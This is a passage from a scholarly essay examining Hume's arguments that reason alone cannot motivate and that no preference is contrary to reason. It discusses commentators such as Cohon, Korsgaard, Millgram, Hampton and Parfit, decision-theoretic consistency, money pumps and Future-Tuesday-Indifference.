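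Rachel Cohon, who wrote the Stanford entry, has a different solution. On her reading, "reason" in this argument means the activity of comparing ideas, not the resulting beliefs. Reasoning ends in a belief, never in a passion or an action. The belief may then produce a passion, but that further event is not reasoning. She compares this to typing a manuscript. If the finished manuscript falls off a desk with a loud noise, it doesn't follow that the typing made the noise. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, a review of a collection of essays, defends much the same reading, on which reason for Hume is the faculty that forms beliefs, and he is calling that faculty inert, not its products.

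Cohon's reading fits the texts well and removes the contradiction between Hume's account of belief and his claim about reason, but it makes that claim much weaker than it first appeared. A rationalist can accept that reasoning about the X-ray ended in a belief and that the belief produced the aversion, and say that reason didn't need to do more than this. Hume himself later says that reason and judgement can be the "mediate cause of an action" (T 3.1.1.16), meaning that they can cause it by way of a passion. So on this reading, Hume disagrees with the rationalists about whether a desire or an action can be the conclusion of a piece of reasoning, as "the tooth will ache" is.

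Charles Pigden and Constantine Sandis instead divide beliefs into two sorts. Sandis points out that Hume's wording varies, from the claim that reason is wholly inactive to the suggestion that a judgement may cause an action "obliquely". He proposes that only beliefs derived from reason alone are inert, so other beliefs can move people. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that, for Hume, beliefs about pleasure and pain seem to affect us however we come by them. The dentist's patient supports the objection, because a belief inferred from an X-ray that the tooth will ache is just as alarming as one based on a twinge. Sandis might reply that an inference about pain also draws on earlier experience of pain, so reason alone did not produce the belief. But then Hume's claim would apply to very few of the beliefs that matter to anyone.

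Elizabeth Radcliffe defends the traditional reading, on which beliefs are inert too, in *Why Beliefs Alone Never Motivate* (1999). In *Reason, Morality, and Hume's "Active Principles"* (2008), a comment on Cohon's book, she describes Cohon's Hume as an anti-rationalist who nevertheless "allows that both beliefs and passions are motivating". Radcliffe accepts that the *Treatise* can be read this way, but she argues that in the *Dissertation on the Passions* and the second *Enquiry* Hume traces all motivation to taste, which she takes to be different from belief.

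Her evidence is good for Hume's later view, but it doesn't show what he meant in 1739, when he had just given belief "a like influence" to that of impressions. The later works don't clearly rule out a role for belief either. The patient's distaste for pain may make the belief about the tooth upsetting, while the belief still sets off the new aversion. Cohon's reading therefore seems better for the *Treatise*, although it makes the argument from the two kinds of reasoning less damaging to rationalism than many readers have supposed.

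Hume can allow that beliefs produce desires without conceding to the rationalists. He can say that only certain beliefs do so, mainly beliefs about pleasure and pain, and that a belief about fitness or about the larger of two quantities does not. But he would then need to show this by observation, because he holds that nobody can know in advance what will cause what. He writes in Book 1 that "any thing may produce any thing", a remark that Sandis uses against the standard reading. Hume therefore cannot rule out by thought alone that the belief "this child is in pain" might produce a wish to help in someone who previously had none.

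Hume's own account of sympathy comes close to being an example. As Millgram points out, Hume thinks that when we infer what another person feels, our belief about it can produce a similar feeling in us. The rationalist will ask why a belief that something is right could not work in the same way. Hume can reply that sympathy depends on how human beings happen to be made, and that a creature without it could hold the same beliefs and feel nothing. But the patient's response to the X-ray also depends on how human beings are made, so the reply does not show that beliefs cannot start desires in people as they are.

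### Korsgaard's objection

Christine Korsgaard, who develops Immanuel Kant's rival view, challenged the argument in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* sets out her objection and replies to it. Korsgaard separates two doubts about practical reason. Content scepticism is the doubt that reason can tell us what to do, beyond how to get what we already want. Motivational scepticism is the doubt that reason could move us even if it did tell us what to do. She argues that motivational scepticism always depends on content scepticism for its force.

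She agrees with Hume that a reason for action must be capable of moving people, but she thinks Humeans misunderstand this requirement. On her view, reasons need only be capable of moving people insofar as those people are rational, and people are not always rational. Rage, grief or illness can stop someone from acting on a good reason, just as they can stop someone from accepting the conclusion of a good argument. So a consideration that fails to move someone may still be a reason, and the person may be failing to respond to it.

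Korsgaard argues that even the means-end reasoning Hume allows motivates only those who can respond to it. She imagines a creature that can work out the means to its ends but is not motivated by what it works out. Causal reasoning and a desire for the end would not get it to act unless it also responded to the thought that a certain action is the means. If Humeans allow that people have this capacity, Korsgaard thinks, they have no special ground for denying that people could also respond to other principles of reason, if there are any. Whether there are any is a question about what reason requires.

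This is a serious objection to the argument from the two kinds of reasoning, because Hume does seem to argue from content to motivation. He first claims that reason can discover only relations of ideas and causal connections, then infers that it cannot move anyone. A Kantian who thinks that reason can also discover what one ought to do will reject the first claim, which Millgram found question-begging. But Hume also argues against Clarke that knowing virtue does not guarantee conforming the will to it. This point seems to hold even if reason can discover what is right.

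Russell develops this second doubt in response to Korsgaard. She says that illness or grief explains why a reason sometimes fails to move a person, but that nothing special needs to explain why it succeeds, since responding to reasons is part of being rational. Russell finds this evasive and compares it to the claim that there are "cold flames", which set things alight without heat. We know roughly why hot flames set things alight. When we ask how cold flames do it, we are told that flames must ignite flammable objects, that anything they fail to ignite was wet or not really flammable, and that nothing more needs explaining. This doesn't explain how cold flames work. Russell thinks the Kantian has likewise told us only what we will call rational, and not how reasoning without any desire gets a body to move.

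Korsgaard compares being moved by a practical reason to believing the conclusion of a sound argument, which also seems to need no special mechanism. Russell answers that the comparison fails because belief changes how someone sees the world, whereas action changes the world, and the sceptic wants to know where the power to do that comes from. He also charges Korsgaard with begging the question by assuming that anything that counts as a reason must be able to move rational people, which the motivational sceptic doubts when a reason has no connection with desire. Russell notes that Korsgaard later acknowledged that her 1986 paper might "give the impression" of settling the matter by stipulation, and he thinks that it does.

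Russell claims only that motivational scepticism is a separate problem which Korsgaard has not solved, not that the Humean view is correct or that no Kantian answer is possible. His example of flames also raises the question of how desires move people, since the Humean says that reasons get their power from desires, as fire gets its power from heat. If the Humean answers that moving people is simply what desires do, that is no more informative than Korsgaard's claim about rationality. This would not have troubled Hume, who thought that in every case of causation we find that one thing regularly follows another, and never see why it must. But by that standard a Kantian doesn't need to give a mechanism either, only evidence that some actions regularly follow from reasoning without help from desire. Such evidence would be hard to recognise, since a Humean can always suggest a desire that the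 agent had not noticed.

Korsgaard also complains that Humeans leave no room for people who truly act irrationally. Suppose someone who wants to lose weight eats a second slice of cake. On Hume's account, it seems, this person must either not want to lose weight or want the cake more, so the choice matches their desires and is not irrational. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* answers by distinguishing a desire's lasting strength from the force it exerts at a particular moment. The sight and smell of the cake may temporarily give a fairly weak desire enough force to win against a stronger one. The person then acts irrationally, because the choice does not best satisfy their long-run desires, but a desire still produces the action. This answers Korsgaard's complaint without giving reason any power to move people, though it requires a standard of rational choice that Hume never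 clearly accepted.

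## The argument that passions represent nothing

Hume expects readers to find his claim that reason is the slave of the passions strange, so he adds another argument to confirm it. Unlike the argument from the two kinds of reasoning, which was about what reasoning can do, this one is about the nature of passions. Hume claims that a passion represents nothing and so cannot be false, and that only something false can be contrary to reason. Scholars call this the representation argument.

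### The two versions

Hume first gives the argument in a single paragraph of Book 2 (T 2.3.3.5). Lee (2010), in *The "original existence" argument*, sets it out as a series of conditionals, which amount to this:

1. Something is contrary to reason only if it represents something and fails to match it.
2. Only copies represent anything.
3. A passion is an original existence, which means that it is not a copy of anything.
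4. So a passion is never contrary to reason.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Hume never states the second premise outright. Cottrell (2021), in *Representation and Copying in Hume's Treatise and Later Works*, explains that interpreters supply it to get from the claim that passions are not copies to the claim that they represent nothing.

Hume repeats the argument in Book 3 (T 3.1.1.9), where he promises to make it more conclusive and better suited to the subject of morals:

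1. Reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood.
2. Truth is agreement, and falsehood disagreement, with the real relations of ideas or with matters of fact.
3. So whatever cannot agree or disagree in this way is neither true nor false, and is not something reason can deal with.
4. Passions, volitions and actions cannot agree or disagree in this way, because they are original facts, complete in themselves.
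5. So they can be neither contrary to reason nor in conformity with it.

The conclusion now rules out agreement with reason as well as conflict, because Hume's rationalist opponents held that virtue consists in conformity to reason. It also now covers actions, which people praise and blame, and volitions, or acts of will.

Adding volitions may fill a gap in the first version. Don Garrett argues in *Hume's Geography of Feeling in A Treatise of Human Nature* that Hume does not count volitions as passions, and that a volition comes between the passion and the movement. For example, anger makes someone want to slam a door, the person wills the arm to move, and the door slams. An argument about passions alone would leave out the middle step. Other commentators think that Hume identified the volition with the desire that moves the person, in which case he added volitions only to be thorough.

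The most important change is that Hume no longer mentions copies. He relies on the claim that passions are neither true nor false, and someone could accept this without accepting that only copies represent. But he gives an odd reason for the claim, which is that passions, volitions and actions imply "no reference to other passions, volitions, and actions". Gratitude for a favour seems to refer to another person's action, and a resolution to apologise refers to an action of one's own. Hume needs "reference" to mean something narrower, such as standing for a thing by being a copy of it.

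### Anger, thirst and height

To explain what he means by an original existence, Hume says that when he is angry he has no more reference to any other object than when he is thirsty, or sick, or "more than five foot high". Height is the clearest example. A woman's passport may state her height wrongly, but her height cannot be wrong about anything, because it doesn't describe anything. Hume thinks anger is like this. A memory of yesterday's anger may be inaccurate, since it is an idea that copies the anger, but the anger was simply a state the person was in.

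Hume calls passions "original" in a different sense from the one he uses at the start of Book 2, where he renames impressions of sensation "original" and impressions of reflection, including the passions, "secondary." As Garrett explains, that division concerns only causes. The burnt cook's fear of the pan is secondary because it arises from the idea of pain, but it is still an original existence because it is not a copy of that idea.

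Cottrell considers thirst a bad example for Hume to use, since being thirsty arguably does involve a reference to the drinks that would quench it. Height and sickness avoid this problem only because they are not directed at anything, whereas anger usually is.

### What a passion is about

Suppose a woman is angry with her brother for selling their mother's piano. Unlike her height, her anger is directed at someone and is about something. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality, which in this sense has nothing to do with acting on purpose. If Hume is denying that anger has it, he seems plainly wrong.

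He also seems to contradict himself. Earlier in Book 2 he distinguishes the cause of pride from its object. If a man is proud of his beautiful garden, the garden is the cause of his pride, and he is its object, because pride directs his attention to himself. Hume likewise says that the object of love or hatred is another person. Qu's *The Simple Duality* collects complaints from commentators who find these claims impossible to reconcile with the paragraph on anger. Annette Baier called it "one very silly paragraph", Terence Penelhum found it wildly implausible, and Robert Fogelin thought it a disaster.

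The usual defence is that an idea accompanying the passion, rather than the passion itself, represents the passion's object. Rachel Cohon and David Owen proposed this in 1997, and Garrett defended much the same view in 2006. On this account, the sister's anger is a feeling, and her idea of her brother selling the piano represents what he did. Cottrell describes a causal version, in which a desire or a fear has an object because an idea of that object causes it, and pride has the self as its object because pride causes the idea of oneself.

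This defence fits what Hume says in the next paragraph, where he traces any falsehood to a judgement that accompanies the passion (T 2.3.3.6). If the brother never sold the piano, the sister's belief is false. On Hume's view her anger is not false, although it will probably stop when she learns the truth.

Others think that the link between passion and idea must be closer than this. Cass Weller, in *The Myth of Original Existence* (2002), holds that an episode of passion is partly made up of its connection with a belief, which gives it its object. On Weller's reading, as Qu describes it, Hume denies only that a passion asserts anything. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *Hume's representation argument against rationalism*, replies to Cohon and Owen, who had found three problems in Hume's case. Sayre-McCord agrees that the case is stronger than it looks, but disagrees about why and questions their solutions.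 Qu counts Sayre-McCord among those who think that Hume denies only that passions represent in this paragraph, and can still say that they are directed at things.

Qu argues that the usual defence makes the link between a passion and its object too loose. Hume says it is "absolutely impossible" for pride to have any object but the self. If pride merely caused the idea of oneself, we should be able to imagine it causing the idea of someone else. In correspondence with Qu, Garrett replied that the causal link is so familiar that it seems necessary. Qu answers that we are just as familiar with the sun rising every morning, yet can easily imagine it not rising tomorrow. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, finds it suspect to separate a passion from what it is about, and therefore rejects Hume's inference that passions cannot be irrational.

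Qu's solution is that pride is by nature directed at the self but does not represent it. For Hume, a perception represents something by resembling it and deriving from it, and something can be directed at a thing without doing either. An arrow on a signpost points to a church without being a picture of one. Hume also says that passions are simple impressions, with no parts, so Qu has to explain how a passion could have both a feeling and a direction. Qu relies on what Hume calls a distinction of reason, the kind we make when we distinguish the colour of a marble globe from its shape, although we cannot separate them.

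Qu's reading is enough for Hume's argument, because Hume can allow that anger is directed at someone as long as the anger itself is neither true nor false. Hume's comparison of anger with height then goes too far, but the argument does not need it. Piper's objection remains serious, because if the thought that her brother betrayed her is part of the sister's anger and does not just accompany it, the anger contains something that can be false.

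### Whether only copies represent

Cottrell raises a different difficulty, about Hume's account of representation. Many scholars think Hume held that a simple perception represents something if and only if it is a copy, and represents only what it copies. Cottrell argues that this cannot be Hume's view, given what Hume says about sympathy, the process by which we catch other people's feelings.

Suppose a man sees his friend in tears. On Hume's account, the sight gives him an idea of sadness, which is a copy of sadness he felt earlier. His lively awareness of himself then passes some of its liveliness to this idea, until the idea becomes actual sadness. The new sadness is a passion, so for Hume it represents nothing. But it also seems to be a copy. Either it is the idea itself, which was a copy and has only become livelier, or it is a new perception that closely resembles the idea and results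 from it, which seems to be all Hume means by copying.

Hume cannot say that added liveliness stops an idea from being a copy. When a dentist's patient infers from an X-ray that a tooth will ache, the idea of toothache becomes a belief by gaining liveliness from what the patient sees. Hume holds that beliefs are ideas and that all ideas represent, so if ideas represent because they are copies, the patient's belief must still be a copy.

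Cottrell uses the example against an interpretation of Hume, but it also threatens the argument itself. The argument's third premise is that no passion is a copy, and the man's sadness seems to be one. If it is, the argument does not show that sadness caught from a friend cannot be contrary to reason.

The premise that only copies represent has problems too. Cottrell reports that some scholars object that Hume describes some sense impressions as representing things, but declines to say what causes those impressions or whether they resemble their causes. Hamid (2015), in *Hume's (Berkeleyan) Language of Representation*, notes that Hume uses the word widely, writing that riches represent the goods of life and that handing over stone and earth represents the transfer of a manor. Hamid proposes that, for Hume, to represent something is to be a sign of it, and that copying is a specially important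 case. On this account even passions signify something, so Hume would have to be denying only that they are copies. The first version of the argument would then fail, and Hume would need the second, which depends on truth and falsehood.

Millgram uses the picture theory of ideas to explain why Hume found it natural to say that passions represent nothing. In the main text of the *Treatise*, Hume held that two ideas of the same thing can differ only in how vivid they are, so imagining a soufflé, believing that there is one and remembering one differ only in vividness. Wanting a soufflé cannot differ from believing that there is one in this way. If a desire were a more vivid belief, extra evidence that there is a soufflé would turn the belief into a desire for it, and if it were a less vivid belief, doubt would do the same. Since neither happens, Hume had to conclude that desires are not pictures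 at all.

In the Appendix to the *Treatise*, Hume admitted he had been wrong to say that ideas of the same thing can differ only in vividness. Millgram thinks this is why the representation argument does not appear in the second *Enquiry*. Cottrell finds no later version of it in the *Dissertation on the Passions* either. Both works contain a compressed version of the argument from the two kinds of reasoning, so it is more likely that Hume had come to doubt the representation argument than that he was only saving space. But the evidence is circumstantial, since he never said why he dropped it.

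### Contradicting and causing

Even if the argument shows that a passion cannot contradict reason, it doesn't follow that reasoning cannot cause one. Hume's own example of sickness shows this. Nausea is neither true nor false, so no argument can contradict it, but a diner who works out that the oysters were bad may immediately feel sick. Similarly, doing sums may calm someone's anger, although no sum contradicts it.

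Hume needs to close this gap, because he presents the second version as one of his proofs that reason "can never either prevent or produce any action or affection" (T 3.1.1.8). In the first version he also moves too quickly, since he treats "oppos'd by" and "contradictory to" as if they meant the same. His attempt to connect the two ideas comes just after the second version, where he denies that reason can "immediately prevent or produce any action by contradicting or approving of it" (T 3.1.1.10). The phrase about contradicting and approving suggests the missing premise:

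1. Reason can immediately produce or prevent something only by showing it to be true or false.
2. Passions, volitions and actions are neither true nor false.
3. So reason cannot immediately produce or prevent them.

Hume never argues for the first of these steps, though his definition of reason gives it some support. If reason is only the discovery of truth and falsehood, it is natural to think that reason gives us new beliefs by showing them to be true, as a proof does with a theorem, and removes old ones by showing them to be false. But the premise can be read as a claim about causes or about conclusions, and on either reading it gives Hume less support than he needs.

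If the premise is about causes, it means that reasoning immediately affects only things that can be true or false. Hume has no right to assume this, because he holds that only experience can show what causes what, and the diner's experience suggests otherwise. He could reply that the reasoning causes the nausea through the belief about the oysters, so the effect isn't immediate. But a rationalist could accept that, as with the dentist's patient.

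If the premise is about conclusions, it means that reasoning can end only in something true or false, which is much more plausible. The diner's reasoning ended in the belief that the oysters were bad, and the nausea resulted from that belief and was not a further conclusion. This version also fits Cohon's reading and explains why Hume wrote "immediately", since he allows that reason can cause an action by way of a passion. Millgram reads the argument's conclusion the same way, because almost any piece of reasoning might influence what someone later does, and Hume had no reason to deny that.

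So the argument shows that a passion is never the conclusion of a piece of reasoning, but leaves open whether beliefs produce passions. Even this weaker result depends on defining reason as nothing but the discovery of truth and falsehood, which opponents will reject. Millgram asks why anyone who believes in practical reasoning should accept this definition, since it rules out their view from the start.

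### Desires with content

Most philosophers now think that desires do have content. A gardener's desire that it will rain tomorrow has the same content as someone else's belief that it will. If it doesn't rain, the belief is false, but the desire is unsatisfied rather than false. Modern Humeans often explain this difference by direction of fit, the idea that beliefs should change to match the world, whereas desires aim to change the world to match them.

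The first version of Hume's argument fails after this change, because a desire that it will rain represents rain. Someone could repair it by saying that a state is contrary to reason only if it presents its content as true and the content is false. If Weller is right that Hume was denying only that passions assert anything, this is close to what Hume meant. The second version needs less repair because it already relies on truth and falsehood. A modern Humean can keep its conclusion and drop the remark that passions are complete in themselves.

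But giving desires content also makes it easier to reason with them. Suppose the gardener wants the tomatoes to survive and believes that they will survive only if someone waters them. Both states are partly about the tomatoes' survival, so the gardener seems able to reason from both to a decision to water the tomatoes. Millgram's Hume could rule this out, because a state with no content cannot be a premise or a reason. A modern Humean has to allow this kind of practical reasoning or find some other objection to it.

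States with content can also conflict when neither is false. Someone may plan to spend all of Saturday in Paris, forget this, and then plan to spend the same day in Rome. Neither plan is true or false, and the person may never have believed that both were possible, but their thinking has gone wrong. A Humean can reply that the plans will merely be frustrated, and that this isn't a conflict with reason in the strict sense. That reply relies on Hume's definition of reason, which the example was meant to put in doubt.

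Fear raises a further problem. Millgram remarks that actual emotions seem both to respond to how things are and to guide action. A man terrified of a spider may sincerely believe that it is harmless, yet his fear still seems to present it as dangerous. If so, the fear is mistaken even though his beliefs are all true, and Hume cannot blame the mistake on a false judgement accompanying it. Hume could reply that the fear is only useless and unpleasant, but many people would say that it gets the spider wrong. The argument is therefore more convincing for a plain desire, such as the gardener's wish for rain, than for fear or for anger, Hume's own example.

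## Why no preference is contrary to reason

People often call a fear or a craving unreasonable, which seems to conflict with Hume's claim that passions are neither true nor false. Hume answers that this description is loosely right in two cases and wrong in all others (T 2.3.3.6). He concludes that a preference may be monstrous or self-destructive without being contrary to reason.

### When people call a passion unreasonable

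Hume's two cases both involve a mistaken belief:

- A passion rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist. A woman hears a noise downstairs at night and is terrified of a burglar, but the cat made the noise.
- A person acting on a passion chooses means that will not achieve the end, because of a mistake about causes and effects. A man with a cold wants to get better and takes antibiotics, which do not work on the viruses that cause colds.

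Reason can correct both people by showing them a truth, but Hume writes, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment". The woman's fear would have been appropriate if there had been a burglar, and there is nothing wrong with the man's wish to get better. In Book 3 Hume says that calling the passion itself unreasonable is a "figurative and improper way of speaking".

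Hume's fruit example covers both cases. Suppose a man wants a persimmon because he expects it to taste delicious, and sets off for the market because he believes it sells them. If a friend convinces him that the persimmons are unripe and chalky, he stops wanting one. If the friend tells him instead that the market is closed, he still wants a persimmon but no longer wants to walk to the market, since the walk was only a means to getting one. In both cases his desires change with his beliefs, or as Hume puts it, our passions "yield to our reason without any opposition" (T 2.3.3.7).

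Hume's wording of the first case is also too narrow for the fruit example, because the persimmon exists and the man is wrong only about its taste. Hume's summary in the next paragraph is better, since it covers any passion "founded on a false supposition".

Hume says that once I learn that an action will not get me what I want, it "must" become indifferent to me. Millgram asks what would follow if it did not. Suppose the man accepts that the persimmon is unripe and wants to eat it anyway. His desire no longer rests on a false belief, so Hume has no grounds for calling it unreasonable, even loosely. On Millgram's reading, people happen to be built so that their desires usually follow their beliefs, and someone whose desires did not would not be making a mistake. Millgram adds that Hume himself thought people already on their way to a place might well still want to reach it after learning that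 there was no point.

### The three preferences

When a passion doesn't involve either kind of mistake, Hume says that "the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it". He gives three examples.

Hume's most famous example is preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. To test his claim, we have to suppose that the person knows the choice means everyone's death, perhaps including their own. If they thought everybody would come back to life the next morning, the preference would rest on a false belief. Once we remove every such error, Hume thinks the preference cannot be contrary to reason, because reason detects falsehood and the preference contains none.

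Hume also says that it would not be contrary to reason for him to choose his "total ruin" to spare an "Indian", or anyone else wholly unknown to him, the least uneasiness. This preference is absurdly generous, whereas the one about the finger is absurdly selfish. Many people who accept that a selfish person can be perfectly rational still think that reason requires us to look after ourselves. In Hume's view, reason does not require us to care about ourselves or anyone else.

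Finally, Hume says that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". The word "acknowledg'd" means that the person has not misjudged which good is greater. A student may know that passing tomorrow's exam matters far more to her happiness than another hour of a computer game, and still keep playing. Such behaviour is common, and Hume thinks it no more mysterious than a one-pound weight lifting a hundred-pound weight on a lever, which it can do if it sits more than a hundred times as far from the pivot. Similarly, a trivial pleasure can produce a stronger desire than a great one if the circumstances favour it. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, held instead that concern for one's good on the whole is part of being rational.

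Hume does not recommend any of these preferences. He says the understanding cannot justify them, so they are not reasonable either, and he can criticise them on other grounds. On his theory, people feel moral disapproval of cruelty, and they would feel it very strongly towards someone who would let the world perish to avoid a scratch. They also admire prudence. Radcliffe (1997), in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*, points to a passage in which Hume esteems a man mainly for his skill in business, because the skill is useful to the man himself. By that standard, the student who keeps playing has a fault of character.

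Hume could also agree that someone with the preference about the finger is mad, if "mad" means that their mind works very differently from other people's. Anyone could make that comparison without finding a false belief in any of those minds.

If Hume is right, no argument could show someone who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of their finger that they are mistaken, so his claim is about more than whether we may call them unreasonable. We could disapprove of them, restrain them or try to change their feelings, but they could accept every truth we told them and still want the same thing.

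### Whether reason requires taking the means

Suppose a woman wants to go to a friend's wedding. She knows the nine o'clock train is the only way to get there, and nothing else she wants to do conflicts with going. But she stays on the sofa and misses the train. Most people would call this irrational. Instrumentalists would agree, because they think reason requires us to take the means to our ends.

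Hume's two cases do not cover the woman on the sofa, because she has not misjudged anything. He describes people who choose inadequate means because they misjudge causes and effects. A guest who misreads the timetable and catches the wrong train makes this kind of mistake.

In separate papers published in the journal Hume Studies in 1995, Millgram and Jean Hampton concluded that Hume did not accept even this rule. Millgram argued that Hume recognised no practical reasoning at all. Hampton, whom Kong (2013) quotes at length in *Hume and Practical Reason*, wrote that on Hume's view someone who fails to pursue her own ends "violates no rational standards of action", because there are no such standards.

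Hampton thought that Hume had good reason to take this position. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. According to an instrumental theory of reason, an action is rational to the extent that it furthers one of the agent's ends.
2. Such a theory must therefore count the woman on the sofa as irrational, although she feels no desire to go to the station.
3. So the rule "take the means to your ends" has authority over her whether or not she feels like following it.
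4. Philosophers who think that nature contains no rules with that kind of authority, and who reject objective moral rules for that reason, must reject this rule as well.

Hampton believed that Hume understood this better than his modern followers, who often find moral requirements mysterious but treat the requirement to take the means to one's ends as common sense. A modern Humean might reply that this requirement is less demanding than Hampton supposed, because the woman can satisfy it by giving up her wish to attend the wedding. But the requirement to either act on a wish or give it up is still not something the woman wants, so the reply only reduces Hampton's problem.

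Korsgaard reached a related conclusion in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). She argues that we cannot be required to take the means to our ends unless other principles direct us to adopt certain ends. Otherwise we could say that the woman on the sofa, like the dieter who eats a second slice of cake, did what she most wanted. We can say that she failed only if we can say that she ought to be pursuing the wedding.

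Hampton also thought that Hume sometimes forgot his own view. In discussing justice, Hume says that self-interest "must necessarily" change direction once people reflect that restraint serves it better, and Hampton suspected he meant that it ought to. This evidence is weak, because Hume uses "must" in the same way when he says that he must become indifferent to useless means, and there he is predicting what will happen.

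Radcliffe defends the traditional view that Hume is an instrumentalist. She argues that an instrumental theory need not include, as Kant's does, a rational requirement to take the means to one's ends. It can be just the view that reason's only practical function is to identify the means to ends that something other than reason sets. She also points out that Kant's requirement is about necessary means, whereas Hume discusses insufficient ones. She quotes a passage in which Hume says that when we adapt means to ends we "are guided by reason and design".

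This reply shows that the two sides partly mean different things by "instrumentalism". Hume certainly thought that people use reason to find means to their ends, as Hampton and Millgram agree. But they deny that he thought it contrary to reason to ignore those means. The *Treatise* supports them on this point, since Hume says there that a passion can be called unreasonable only when it comes with a false judgement. Millgram allows that the second *Enquiry* looks more instrumentalist, and suggests that Hume may have changed his mind.

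Kong criticises both sides. She objects that Hampton measures Hume against a Kantian idea of reason as a source of commands, which he would not have recognised. In her view, Hume does have a conception of practical reason, and it consists in expressing and examining the values that people in a society share. Her objection is fair as a warning about vocabulary. But her own account is hard to find in T 2.3.3.6, where Hume says that the understanding can neither justify nor condemn a preference free of error.

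Some philosophers think Hume had no theory of rational action and did not need one. In *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, Sugden (2006) argues that Hume gave a complete explanation of how people act without ever calling an action rational. According to Hubin (1999) in *What's Special About Humeanism*, modern "Humean" theories of rationality descend from Hume's work but are not his.

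### Consistent and inconsistent preferences

Modern decision theory, which economists and philosophers use to describe rational choice, resembles Hume's view in allowing people to have any ends. But it requires their preferences to be consistent. The best-known requirement is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If someone's preferences satisfy the theory's conditions, we can represent them with numbers called utilities, giving higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. These numbers describe what the person would choose and do not measure pleasure.

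The preference about the finger passes this test easily. These utilities describe one person who has it:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| The world survives and the finger is unhurt | 100 |
| The world ends and the finger is unhurt | 99 |
| The world survives and the finger has a scratch | 1 |
| The world ends and the finger has a scratch | 0 |

This person would rather the world survived, other things being equal, but its survival is worth only 1 to them, while an unhurt finger is worth 99. They can even deal sensibly with risk. Suppose they can either destroy the world and keep the finger unhurt for certain, or spare the world and run a risk *q* of a scratch. Destroying the world gives them 99. Sparing it gives them 100 with probability 1 − *q* and 1 with probability *q*, which averages 100 − 99*q*. So they will destroy the world whenever the risk of a scratch is greater than 1 in 99,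 which is a horrifying policy but not an inconsistent one.

A harmless set of preferences can fail the same test. Suppose a man prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum, and a plum to an apple. No numbers can represent these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the plum's, and the plum's higher than the apple's.

Philosophers usually argue that such a cycle is irrational because it turns the man into a "money pump". He starts with an apple, and a trader offers him a plum in exchange for the apple and a penny. He prefers plums to apples, so he agrees. The trader then offers him a pear for the plum and a penny, and he agrees again. Finally the trader sells him back the apple for the pear and a penny. He now has his original apple and is three pence poorer. After a hundred rounds he has lost three pounds, although he made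 every trade because he preferred what he would get.

The argument assumes that the man considers each offer on its own. If he can see where the trades are leading, he may refuse the first one and lose nothing, although he must then keep a fruit when he could have had one he likes better. Without relying on the trader, Derek Parfit (1984) says in *Reasons and Persons* that a set of desires can be irrational even when none of the desires in it is, and gives a cycle of three preferences as his example.

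Hume could call the cycle unreasonable if it rested on beliefs. Suppose the man prefers the apple to the pear because he thinks it will give him more pleasure, and has similar beliefs about the other two pairs. These beliefs cannot all be true, because if one pleasure is greater than a second and the second is greater than a third, the first is greater than the third. At least one preference would then rest on a false supposition, as the desire for the unripe persimmon did.

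But Hume allows people to prefer what they know to be the lesser good, so he must also allow a cycle that does not rest on such beliefs. The man may know exactly how much he would enjoy each fruit, and even know about the trader's scheme, and still have all three preferences. He would then have made neither of the two kinds of mistake Hume describes. Sugden reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that, for Hume, desires have no propositional content. They do not represent anything as true, so they cannot contradict one another as beliefs can.

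So Hume could treat the money pump as information about what the cycle will cost, which will probably influence a man who cares about his money. A modern decision theorist who says that the man would be irrational even if he didn't care about the money goes beyond anything in the *Treatise*.

### Future Tuesdays

Many philosophers doubt that reason requires only consistency. Parfit thought that some desires are intrinsically irrational. Hubin explains that such a desire must be irrational whatever else the person believes or wants. The three preferences about fruit are not irrational in this way, since none of them would be irrational without the other two.

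Parfit's best-known example is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. He cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future except Tuesdays. He never cares about pain or pleasure he will feel on a future Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes he cares about it in the normal way. He would therefore choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday.

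Parfit removes every false belief from the story. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar. By Hume's account, then, his preference is not contrary to reason. Parfit says that it plainly is, since the man prefers the worse of two pains only because it will happen on a Tuesday, which "is no reason".

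Parfit thinks it is not irrational to love cold showers or to hate the sound of squeaking chalk, because people cannot be mistaken in liking or disliking a sensation. He also allows that someone might sensibly choose the worse of two pains as a penance or to become tougher. But he objects to caring less about some pains than about others that are just as bad, when the line between them is arbitrary. Another of his examples is a man who cares greatly about everyone within a mile of his home and very little about people a quarter of a mile further away.

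A disagreement about what reason is underlies the example. Parfit says that Hume found no desire irrational because he thought that reasoning concerns only beliefs. Parfit holds that there are also reasons for acting. If I help someone, my reason is usually that they need help, not that I want to help them. On this view, a desire is irrational when its object is in no respect worth wanting. Hume could ask how we find out what is worth wanting, if not by noticing what people want or approve of.

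A follower of Hume might say that people who knew the facts and thought clearly would not have such preferences. Parfit answers that this is either a definition or a prediction. If it is a definition, so that nobody who is indifferent to future Tuesdays counts as thinking clearly, then the Humean has already assumed that the indifference is irrational. If it is a prediction, it may be false, and even if it is true, a theory of rationality should be able to explain what would be wrong with someone who had the preference.

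Parfit uses the imaginary man to raise doubts about a common attitude he calls the bias towards the near. Many people put off an ordeal although they know it will be worse later. Parfit (1995) says in an interview that the delay will not make the ordeal less painful when it comes, "or any less ours". Hume describes the same bias. Parfit (1984) quotes his remark that when he thinks about an action a year away, "I always resolve to prefer the greater good". Hume goes on to say that when the time comes, a new inclination towards the nearer good appears. Hume regards this as a weakness in human nature, but he does not call it a mistake of reason.

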